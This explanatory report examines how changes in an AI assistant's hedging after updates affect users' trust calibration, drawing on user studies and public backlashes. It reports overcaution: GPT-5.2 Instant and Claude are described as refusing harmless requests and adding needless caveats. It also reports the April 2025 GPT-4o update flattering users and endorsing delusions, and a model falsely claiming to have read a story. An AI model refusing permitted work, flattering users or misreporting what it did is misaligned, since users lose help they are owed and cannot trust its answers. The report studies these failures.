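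That matters because the equations assume the user always finds out whether an answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of good advice persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of bad advice 21%. Without that feedback, the AI with the good record persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one with the bad record 48%. A user who never discovers her errors might stay on the first row of the table above, still expecting 92%.

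People's beliefs may also change less smoothly than the equations imply. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people saw whether an AI was right on each of 30 tasks and then reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of cases, the report didn't change at all. Reports were more likely to change when the result was further from what the person expected. A real user might therefore keep expecting 92% accuracy through several errors and then lower that estimate sharply. Biswas and colleagues caution, however, that an unchanged report can hide a small change in belief.

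### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only an assistant's hedging style partway through use. The case that such a change misleads people therefore rests on separate findings about how people read hedges, learn from feedback, and cope when an AI starts making different mistakes. Together, these findings make the effect likely but don't show how large it is.

The closest experiment comes from a study by Zhou and colleagues. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI that used hedges and strengtheners, and learned after each round whether they had decided well. For one group, the AI sounded certain about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. For another, it hedged on five right ones. In the last 30 rounds, the AI's wording matched its accuracy for everyone, but the first group still averaged 86%, compared with 98% for the second.

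So an early period of misleading wording can affect later decisions. But these participants had no reliable style to learn before the wording changed, whereas a long-standing user has had months with one. Each group also had only 25 people. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove careless ones, which may also have removed some of the people the wording confused most. Dhuliawala and colleagues likewise found that five miscalibrated examples affected later trust, but their AI stated its confidence in numbers.

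Wang and Yin's (2023) study of AI explanations, *Watch Out for Updates*, comes closer to the right design. Participants received an AI's advice on whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. After 15 cases, they were told that the AI had been updated. Every group received the same advice for the next 15 cases, but the two features the AI gave as its reasons differed from the old version's by varying amounts. The change had no reliable effect on how often people followed the advice. But on loans, where they could judge whether the reasons made sense, people said they trusted the AI more when its new reasons fitted what they already believed about lending, and less when they didn't.

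A change in hedging may still affect reliance. Wang and Yin never told participants which advice was right, so nobody could learn to use the reasons as a sign of accuracy. But a user who has learned that "I think" means a 60% chance of being right uses that rule directly to decide which answers to accept.

An experimenter could adapt their design by showing one group the old hedging style in the first half and the new style in the second, while another group sees the new style from start to finish. Both groups would get the same questions and answers, with feedback throughout. If both accepted too many errors in the second half, the new hedges would be less informative. If only the first group did, the cause would be that it was still reading the hedges the old way.

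## Whether users notice the change and how quickly they relearn

When an assistant's hedging changes, users who still interpret its hedges the old way can adjust in two ways. They may notice the change and become more careful, or they may slowly learn the new style from answers that turn out wrong, without noticing that anything changed. Researchers have tested both, though mostly with systems that aren't chatbots or that state their confidence in numbers.

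### Spotting a silent change of model

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. In each of eight trials, participants saw a portrait and a list of similar faces from a face-recognition model, and marked any that showed the same person. The website chose at random between two Microsoft models, one from 2017 and one from 2021, without telling participants which was in use. From the second trial on, participants judged whether the model seemed the same as in the previous trial.

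The older model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the newer one 20. Participants even saw the number of results from both trials while making the comparison.

Participants did no better than chance, judging 48.87% of 1,764 comparisons correctly. They reported a change in 56.98% of the comparisons where the model had changed and in 61.62% of those where it hadn't. The first figure therefore doesn't show even a weak ability to notice changes, because participants tended to answer "different" in both cases. This is likely because nearly every trial used a new photograph, so the results looked different anyway.

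Participants judged whether the model had changed mainly by how accurate it seemed. The more their accuracy ratings for two trials differed, the more likely they were to report a change, while differences in speed and in the number of faces had no significant effect. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the newer model 33.6 on average and the older one 18.3, without knowing which was which, but a single trial was too noisy to reveal a switch. Someone who uses an assistant for weeks might similarly feel that it has improved without being able to say when.

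With the newer model, people also scrolled through about 12 fewer faces, spent 17 seconds less on each search, and were more willing to call a face a match. They found slightly more of the true matches (62.6% against 56.1%) and made false matches about as often as with the older model. Believing that the model had changed led them to scroll through about two more faces, but otherwise had almost no effect on their behaviour. So even users who suspect an update may not change how they use the model.

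Eight trials gave participants little time to become familiar with either model, and their detection did not improve over the trials. But repeated questions on the website about whether anything had changed gave them an advantage over ordinary users.

### What users think has changed

For a second study, Mohanty and colleagues recruited ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website the experiment had imitated. They knew the site had added a new model and could switch between it and the older one with a button. Over two weeks, each user investigated ten photographs and kept a diary. They preferred the newer model for 54 photographs, the older one for 27, and both together for 19.

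The participants' explanations of the difference contradicted each other. One thought the newer model matched eyes and ears better, while another thought the older one used a wider range of features. Two suspected that the older model gave extra weight to headgear, and one concluded that the newer model could read writing in the photographs. Some found the newer model faster, though both took the same time to retrieve results. All ten had experience with the old version and could compare the two side by side, which chatbot users usually can't do after an update.

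Something similar may have happened when OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, and many users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later models through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each, and scored the replies from 1 to 10. All three models averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 for empathy, with no significant difference. However, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.20 compared with 8.41) and lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 compared with 9.70). Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had felt a real change but wrongly described it as a loss of empathy.

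The scores don't support a conclusion that strong. They came from the researchers' own automated tool, and most were so close to the maximum that a modest loss of warmth might not have shown up. Users who called the new models "cold" may have meant their tone or rhythm, which the tool didn't score separately. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and some users who complained were probably comparing GPT-4o with a larger one.

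A user who misidentifies a change in an assistant may adjust her trust in the wrong way. Suppose an update removes the assistant's hedges and she concludes that it has become less intelligent. She may then trust all its answers less, when it would be more useful to check some of its unhedged statements. If she instead concludes that it has become more knowledgeable, she will trust its unhedged statements even more.

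### How far this carries over to conversation

Users might notice a change in a chatbot's hedging more easily than a change of face-recognition model, because they can read the chatbot's hedges, whereas a face-recognition model doesn't use words. But they rarely ask a chatbot the same question twice, so they face the same difficulty as people who saw a new photograph in each trial. A new answer may sound surer because the assistant has changed or because the question was easier.

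Users of Anthropic's programming assistant noticed changes in the spring of 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, none of which altered the underlying model. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Users complained that the assistant had become forgetful and repetitive, which fits the bug well. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to tell from normal variation, and its own tests failed to reproduce the problems.

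Many users together can detect a fault that a company's tests miss. Each Claude Code user saw only part of the fault, however, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms they described varied wildly depending on when they used the assistant and for what. Programmers also have an unusual advantage because they can run the code and see whether it works. Complaints don't reveal how many people noticed nothing, or how many complained when nothing had changed. With the face-recognition models, false alarms were more common than missed changes.

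A change in style may be harder to notice if it happens mid-conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested software designed to detect from a reply whether one model has secretly replaced another. When Anthropic's Haiku stood in for its Sonnet model, the software identified 87% of Haiku's replies in conversations Haiku had handled from the start, but only 54% when it had taken over from Sonnet partway through. The replacement seems to pick up some of Sonnet's style from the earlier conversation. It is unknown whether people miss the change in the same way, but a user with one long-running chat might encounter the new hedging style only when she starts another.

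Some changes in hedging are also easier to detect than others. A calculation for the invented assistant's bolder and more cautious updates illustrates this. It assumes that a user knows the old rates exactly, remembers every answer, and wants an 80% chance of catching a real change with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| What changed | Old rate | New rate | Answers she needs | Must she learn whether they were right? |
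|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with a hedge, bolder version | 40% | 10% | About 14 | No |
| Accuracy of plain statements, bolder version | 95% | 90% | About 170 plain ones | Yes |
| Accuracy of hedged answers, cautious version | 58% | 79% | About 35 hedged ones | Yes |

She could notice within a day or two that the bolder version hedges less. But she can't tell from this how much to trust its unhedged statements, because the assistant might have dropped its hedges after becoming more accurate. To learn how reliable they are, she needs about twelve times as many answers as she needed to notice the change, and she has to know which of them were wrong. Real users have imperfect memories, so these figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

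### After five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala and colleagues used a betting game to study how quickly people adjust after seeing errors. Each participant saw 60 questions with made-up premises, so that nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that decision. They then found out whether they had won.

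The AI was normally right 70% of the time. It stated between 45% and 85% confidence when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. For one group, it behaved like this throughout. For another, it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then returned to normal.

After that, the second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw no such mistakes. The groups may have differed from the start, so the researchers also compared people's bets with their own earlier ones. By this measure, the five mistakes lowered bets by 1.4 cents.

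A follow-up varied the number of confident mistakes from none to nine:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Decisions right, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Decisions right, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
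| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

In the row for five mistakes, people's judgement had nearly recovered by the end, with 90% of decisions right against 92% for those who saw no mistakes. Their bets had not recovered at all. This was expensive. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for every cent she bets, so a 5.3-cent bet earns about 4.2 cents. Had they bet 6.8 cents, like the group without mistakes, they would have earned about 5.4. (This assumes that people were equally accurate on large and small bets.)

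Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets to measure trust in the AI. But a participant could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a small bet shows that she was unsure of her decision, whether she bet for or against the AI. The five mistakes may have reduced participants' faith in their own ability to interpret the AI's confidence as much as their faith in the AI. A user of an updated assistant could likewise judge most of its answers correctly but still double-check them.

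When the AI was right five times with only 10% to 40% confidence, people bet less than those who saw no miscalibrated answers but more than those who saw confident mistakes. The difference in earnings between these last two groups was smaller. People earned 4.2 cents per question after underconfident answers and 4.0 after overconfident ones, compared with 5.2 for those who saw neither.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In another experiment, the AI answered trivia and mathematics questions, labeled by subject, and made confident mistakes in only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the loss carried over. If an update makes an assistant overconfident about medicine, some users will probably doubt its recipes too. That would be reasonable if the update had affected every subject, but users can't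 easily tell whether it did.

All this happened in under seven minutes on average. "Lasting" distrust here means distrust that survived another 45 questions. A night's sleep might have weakened it. Dhuliawala and colleagues suspect that people would react less strongly if they went longer between uses.

### Learning from hedges instead of percentages

The trivia game by Zhou and colleagues was similar, but the AI expressed its confidence in words. People were shown answers to questions about little-known capital cities and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up later. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. Half the answers were wrong, so anyone who always relied on the AI would finish with zero.

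In the group with well-calibrated wording, the AI used a strengthener with every right answer and a hedge with every wrong one. Participants started out relying on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with hedges. After about 20 rounds, these figures were 99% and about 1%. Participants had very little to learn because the AI used its phrases as they expected.

The two groups that saw misleading wording in the first 20 rounds followed different courses:

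| Wording in the first 20 rounds | Decisions right, first 20 rounds | Decisions right, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners on five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Hedges on five right answers | 66% | 98% |

Unnecessary hedges did more harm at first, but only the confident mistakes had a lasting effect. People who saw the confident mistakes also became slightly more likely to rely on hedged answers (9%, compared with 3% in a group without feedback), even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Perhaps they had concluded that neither confident nor hedged wording was a good guide to accuracy. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to be very reliable.

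The researchers describe people in the overconfident group as overreliant because they accepted 81% of answers with a strengthener when only 66% of those were right. But under the game's scoring, they would have done even better on average by accepting all of them. An answer with a 66% chance of being right earns an average of 0.32 points if the player accepts it and nothing if she looks it up. The participants lost points because the AI's wording was unreliable, and they couldn't have avoided that by interpreting it differently.

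A separate group of 25 people relied on nearly 90% of plain statements, but they never learned which answers were right. The groups that got feedback saw only strengtheners and hedges. We therefore can't tell from the game how long people would take, after an update deletes hedges, to stop treating a plain statement as a confident one, which is what the user in the opening case has to learn.

In both games the AI soon became trustworthy again, but an update can also cause a lasting decline. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from people who solved chess problems with an AI whose advice suddenly deteriorated. Their performance dropped sharply, then recovered only partly over the next ten trials. Some of that loss was unavoidable because they no longer had good advice, and ten trials is a short time. The partial recovery would be consistent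 with people following the AI out of habit at first and then growing warier.

### Why some overconfidence may be easier to unlearn

The participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment adapted to an overconfident AI as well as to an underconfident one, which seems to contradict the results of both games. Part of the conflict comes from the studies using different measures. Li and Steyvers counted correct judgements, with one cent at stake on each. By that measure, Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants almost recovered too. Their lasting change was in the size of their bets, and Li and Steyvers measured nothing comparable. The 86% in the capital-city game is harder to explain this way because it is also a count of correct decisions.

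One possible explanation is that people can learn a consistent offset but not occasional confident errors. Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI exaggerated on every trial, so its right answers still had higher scores than its wrong ones. Participants could adjust by raising their cut-off from 50% to 75%. In the capital-city game, confident mistakes were worded like confident right answers. In the betting game, the scores for confident mistakes overlapped with those for right answers or were even higher, while ordinary mistakes scored lower. No single cut-off could separate right answers from wrong ones in either game. People could do little except become more cautious in general, and they then had no clear signal that the confident errors had stopped.

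No one has tested this hypothesis directly. The experiments also differed in other ways. Li and Steyvers' AI was overconfident from the start, while in the betting game the mistakes came after the AI had been reliable for ten questions and may have felt like a betrayal. One game expressed confidence in words, and the other experiments used numbers. A fair test would show two groups the same number of confident mistakes. One group would see them from an AI that consistently exaggerated its confidence, and the other would see them scattered among accurate confidence scores.

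Li and Steyvers' equations at least suggest that the lasting caution needs some special explanation. In their model, baseline trust moves after each answer by a learning rate $\alpha_b$ times the surprise. If confidence sensitivity stays fixed and the user expects an accuracy $v$ close to the true one, the average gap between her baseline trust and its correct value shrinks with each answer as

$$\text{gap}_{t+1} \approx \bigl(1 - \alpha_b\,v(1-v)\bigr)\,\text{gap}_t$$

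With a learning rate of 0.3 and an AI that is right 70% of the time, each answer removes about 6% of the gap, so only about 5% should remain after 45 normal answers. The bets in the game showed no sign of this recovery. Either people learn more slowly after a shock, or bets depend on something the equations leave out, such as how much people trust their own judgement.

If the hypothesis is right, users would relearn most easily after an update that shifted all of an assistant's expressed confidence by the same amount. Real updates are unlikely to be that uniform. Training on mathematics problems left the Cohere model well calibrated in mathematics but poorly calibrated on obscure facts, and a user who asks about both would see confident errors that follow no obvious rule.

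### Beliefs that stay where they are

Both games measured what people did. The experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed also recorded what people expected of the AI after each answer, and about two thirds of those reports didn't change.

The researchers compared the reports with those of an ideal learner. Suppose someone starts out expecting an accuracy of $p_0$, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen $S$ answers. After $c$ right answers and $f$ wrong ones, she should expect

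$$p = \frac{S\,p_0 + c}{S + c + f}$$

On average, people's reports moved about half as far as this formula predicts, but the reports that changed at all moved 95% as far. People who seemed slow to adjust on average were mostly leaving their answer unchanged and occasionally correcting it by about the full amount. The 95% describes only the reports that changed. It doesn't measure how well people learn, because leaving out the unchanged reports is bound to make people look more responsive.

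Some of the unchanged reports may hide small changes of mind or reflect tiredness after 30 rounds. But the people whose reports never changed during a task started out about as inaccurate as the others. Their expectations were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the beginning and the end, while other people's average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The two groups had seen equally surprising results. AI literacy, self-confidence and general trust in automation did not reliably predict whose reports would stay the same during a task.

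People changed their reports less often when they already had high expectations of the AI, and slightly more often in the first three rounds of a task than later. Both patterns suggest that someone who has had good results with an assistant for a long time may be slow to adjust when it changes, though each task lasted only ten rounds.

Even an ideal learner can be slow if she doesn't know that anything has changed. In the opening case, plain statements used to be right 95% of the time and are right 88% of the time after the update. If the user's belief rests on 400 earlier plain answers, then after 100 new ones, of which 88 are right, the formula gives

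$$\frac{400 \times 0.95 + 88}{400 + 100} = 93.6\%$$

She has made only a fifth of the adjustment. If she knew about the update and gave her old experience the weight of only 10 answers, the same 100 answers would bring her to 88.6%. Noticing a change therefore speeds up relearning even when the user doesn't know what changed, because it gives her a reason to discount old evidence. An update notice could have the same effect.

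### When users never find out

This relearning depends on users finding out whether answers were right, which they often can't do with a real assistant. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people who take expert advice often lack the knowledge to check it. Many people turn to an assistant because they lack that kind of knowledge.

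Hardly anyone has measured how often users check answers or discover mistakes. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a pilot survey of students and staff at a German university campus. In its last round, 23 people worked on four mathematics problems, with the option of using ChatGPT. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest. There, participants overestimated their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points, and fewer thought they could prove their solutions were correct. This suggests that people are least able to check an answer when it is most likely to be wrong. But the survey was tiny, had no comparison group, and asked people whether they could verify an answer but did not record whether they did.

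Missing feedback affects the two kinds of update differently. Suppose the user of the invented assistant asks 20 questions a day and still checks every hedged answer. The cautious version hedges 70% of its answers, so she checks 35 hedged answers in two and a half days. By then she has a good chance of noticing that a hedged answer is less likely to be wrong than before.

With the bolder version, the user needs to learn whether about 170 plain statements were right, but she no longer checks them. If she happens to find out for one in ten, she has to receive about 1,900 answers first, which would take about three months. The assistant may change before then. DeepSeek's ten documented changes to the model behind "deepseek-chat" came, on average, less than two months apart.

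## What the public backlashes to model changes show

Users may miss a change in an assistant's hedging, but some updates have provoked loud public protest. The best-known cases involve ChatGPT. Twice in 2025, OpenAI brought back an older model within days of replacing it. Researchers have since analysed thousands of posts about changes like these. The posts are good evidence of what angered people, but much weaker evidence of whether they trusted the assistant too much or too little.

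### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the assistant became noticeably sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), supported delusions and destructive plans. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

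OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It made no announcement because it expected the change to be subtle.

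Sycophancy can upset trust calibration even if the hedges stay the same, because users treat an assistant's approval as a sign that an idea is good. Suppose half of a user's plans are good. The old version of her assistant approves 80% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, so a plan it approves has an 80% chance of being good. An update then makes it approve 98% of the good plans and 90% of the bad ones. An approved plan now has a 52% chance of being good, barely higher than the 50% chance for any of her plans, but she still believes the chance is 80%.

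### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used their feedback to develop GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, and GPT-5.2, released that December.

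OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business customers could still use it in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The company justified the retirement on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure is a poor measure of how many people would have liked to use it, because only paying subscribers could select a model, as Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the April 2025 rollback, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million a week.

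OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, after only about four months. Existing conversations continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A user could therefore return to an old chat and find a different model answering, possibly with a different hedging style.

### What Reddit users wrote before and after each release

The largest study of these reactions is *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, by Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026). They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities, written between October 2022 and December 2025, and used a language model to label posts that discussed only one AI model as positive, neutral or negative. They compared the posts from equal periods before and after each release, using 46 days for OpenAI and 55 for Anthropic.

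| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the small fall in positive posts after Claude 4.1. GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release in the study with enough earlier posts for a fair comparison. Negative posts fell after GPT-5.1, but by less than half as much as they had risen after GPT-5. The two figures have different baselines, because the "before" period for GPT-5.1 began about seven weeks after GPT-5 came out, when some of the anger may already have faded.

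Rahimzadeh and colleagues also used a language model to sort the posts by theme. After GPT-5, the share of posts complaining of worse performance rose by 9.3 points. Shares also rose for disappointment that the model hadn't lived up to its publicity (8.8 points), remarks about an unexpected downgrade or version change (7.4), frustration over removed features (6.8), and complaints about inconsistent behaviour (5.9). After GPT-5.1, frustration over removed features fell by 9.2 points and complaints about limitations and censorship fell by 10.6.

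Two themes relate more closely to trust calibration. After GPT-5.1, "Trust & Reliability", which covers errors, inconsistencies and downtime that reduce trust, fell by 10.5 points. "Trust & Hallucination", which covers factual errors, bias and loss of trust in the output, rose by 3.0 points. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) These changes don't establish that GPT-5.1 was more dependable but made more confident errors, because the software could have put similar complaints under either theme. It processed the posts in batches of about a thousand and compared each post only with the themes it had found in that batch.

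Claude 4 had the most favourable reception in the study, largely because Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, widely available at the same time. Claude Code was mentioned in 64 of 100 sampled posts from themes that became more common after the release, compared with 13 of 100 from themes that became less common. Complaints about prices and usage limits still rose by 3.1 points. The next release, Claude 4.1, was received badly. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute most of this to new weekly usage limits and a bug that made one model perform worse for several days, both of which coincided with the release. These findings don't show whether people found either model's confidence easier to interpret.

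The method can also miss a serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025, and the negative share of posts fell by 2.5 points over the next 46 days, even though that period included the whole sycophancy episode. The bad update lasted only a few days, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that long windows can smooth out brief reactions. Their labels are also imperfect, since the language model agreed with the majority of three human raters on only 82% of 150 test posts.

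### Attachment, work and the loss of choice

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the protest hashtag #Keep4o from X between 6 and 14 August 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts. About 13% of them described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, about 27% described an emotional attachment to it, and about 6% did both. Everyone in the sample had used a hashtag calling for GPT-4o's return, so these percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general.

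The posts about work bear most directly on trust calibration. People had learned GPT-4o's quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built routines around its output, and the switch made much of that knowledge useless. Some had presumably also learned when to double-check its answers, but Lai did not record this. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and the complaints Lai quotes are mostly about creativity, nuance and tone.

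Losing the choice of model seems to have changed how people protested. Lai used lists of phrases to find posts about lost choice and posts containing demands about rights, consent or a say in decisions. These demands appeared in 27.7% of the posts about lost choice and 14.9% of the others, and in 51.6% of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language about grief and friendship was not significantly more common in posts about lost choice. The difference in demands is partly to be expected, because a person who complains of having no choice is already close to claiming a right to one. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could have provoked some of the anger even if GPT-4o's replacement had been better in every respect.

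Complaints also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) sorted 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, over 90% of them from X. He found emotional attachment in 78% of the 74 Japanese posts and 38% of the 76 English ones. English speakers more often responded with jokes, insults or criticism of OpenAI. Only six posts were mainly about the models' performance. Naito put each post in only one category, so a post that mourned GPT-4o as a friend and also called GPT-5 less accurate would probably have counted only as emotional attachment.

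Naito attributes the difference to a greater emphasis on relationships in Japanese culture. It could also come from differences in who uses X in each country and what they use it for, which the sample can't rule out. The sample also can't show that Japanese users relied on GPT-4o more, since a person can be fond of an assistant and still check its facts.

On at least one measure, the protesters who wanted GPT-4o back were asking for a less trustworthy model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another AI play a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model in the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Human graders scored every reply for flattery, harmful advice, raising the emotional stakes and treating delusions as true. GPT-4o scored about three times as high as GPT-5 on these behaviours combined. GPT-5 still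 flattered the simulated user and rarely pushed back, so its agreement was far from a reliable sign that an idea was sound. These were extreme conversations, and the result may not carry over to questions about tax or history. But it shows that a new model can be less popular than the old one even when its agreement is a better sign that an idea is sound.

### Complaints about caution in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledges feedback from ChatGPT users that the previous everyday model, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused harmless questions and sounded "overly cautious or preachy". The company released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, promising fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". It also reported that hallucinations on questions about medicine, law, finance and similar subjects fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web and 19.7% when it couldn't.

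This is the clearest public case of a developer removing caveats because users disliked them. Whether it made users safer depends on which caveats disappeared. Suppose the assistant in the opening case, which made eight errors in its "I think" answers and four in its plain ones, now makes a fifth fewer errors of both kinds. Suppose the update also deletes "I think" from half of the hedged answers, regardless of whether they are correct. The plain answers would then contain 6.4 errors on average instead of 4, so a user who checks only hedged answers would accept more errors than before, even though the assistant makes fewer overall. To avoid this increase, the update could delete no more than one hedge in eight.

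Most of the caveats OpenAI describes are of a different kind. In one example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of an arrow over a very long distance. GPT-5.2 Instant begins with a long explanation of what it can't help with for safety reasons, while GPT-5.3 Instant starts with the physics. Removing such a preamble doesn't take away any information about whether the physics is right.

Another of OpenAI's examples shows that a model can be overcautious about sensitive subjects and overconfident about facts. When asked about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason, GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets without hedging, though that contract was from the year before. GPT-5.3 Instant correctly named Kyle Tucker, calling him "the clear answer". OpenAI has published no figures on how often the new model is right when it sounds this sure.

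Release notes don't help users much with this question. OpenAI's list at least five changes to the style of its everyday models between 22 January and 28 May 2026. In the 10 February entry, OpenAI promises responses that are "more measured and grounded in tone", which could mean more hedges, fewer exclamation marks or neither.

Claude's users had similar complaints. The technology journalist Grush (2026), in *I used to love Claude*, wrote that newer models had become preachy and quick to assume bad intentions. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to help him with a short story in which aliens cast doubt on religious history, but agreed when he entered the same prompts in a new conversation. A few unlucky refusals can look like a change in the model, so there is reason to be cautious about his impression of a trend. The article's poll received 168 votes, with 36% for Claude having become far too preachy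 and 39% for having had no problems.

Only one of these complaints is directly about whether hedges mean anything. In the LessWrong post *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) objected that models from OpenAI and Anthropic hedge or disagree slightly out of habit. In his example, Claude Opus 5.5 called a claim wrong but a weaker version of it plausible. He wrote that such wording seems to have "little relation to the actual truth value" of the claim. If he is right, users should ignore it, just as they should ignore the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The complaint resembles Bakhshi's finding about "performed hesitancy", but Horn did not count cases or link the habit to a particular update. He suspects that it may come from attempts to prevent sycophancy.

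### Loud protests and quiet errors

None of the studies of these backlashes measured whether people accepted right answers and checked wrong ones. People can protest loudly even if their trust is only slightly miscalibrated. Someone who misses GPT-4o's warmth, for example, may check the same answers as before. The protest could even help users by alerting them to the change. Almost anyone who followed the news in August 2025 had that warning, but users of a quietly updated assistant do not.

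It is also plausible that users accept more of a model's confident errors and hardly anyone complains. Users who check a needlessly hedged answer learn that it was right, but they can't complain about an accepted error that they never discover. The table uses the invented assistant with a bolder and a more cautious update to show how much this could matter. It assumes that the user checks every hedged answer and eventually discovers one in ten of the errors she accepts.

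| Version | Needless hedges per 100 answers | Errors she accepts | Accepted errors she discovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 23 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Bolder | 4 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Cautious | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The bolder version gives her far less to complain about, despite the extra errors. She would have more cause for complaint than with the old version only if a discovered error annoyed her more than 30 times as much as a needless hedge. That is possible when the stakes are high, such as when a lawyer files an invented citation, but unlikely for a wrong date in a pub quiz.

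People do complain about confident errors when they can recognise them. Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase one post from a user who asked GPT-5 to critique a piece of fiction. The user reported that it hallucinated twice in one session and pretended to have read the story. Someone who knows a story well can spot an invented detail in it but might accept one about a medicine.

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is the best evidence that users won't welcome every change that makes an assistant more pleasant. People publicly objected to an update that testers had liked. But the flattery was so heavy that users could easily recognise it without outside knowledge, and AI experts and former executives joined in the criticism. Unhedged wrong answers about obscure facts would be much harder to recognise.

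Developers use complaints and ratings to decide what to change next. OpenAI trained the April 2025 update partly on users' ratings, and it removed caveats from GPT-5.3 Instant after users objected to them. If users mostly complain about hedges they didn't need, a developer who follows their feedback will tend to produce a model that hedges less.

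## How developers can limit the disruption

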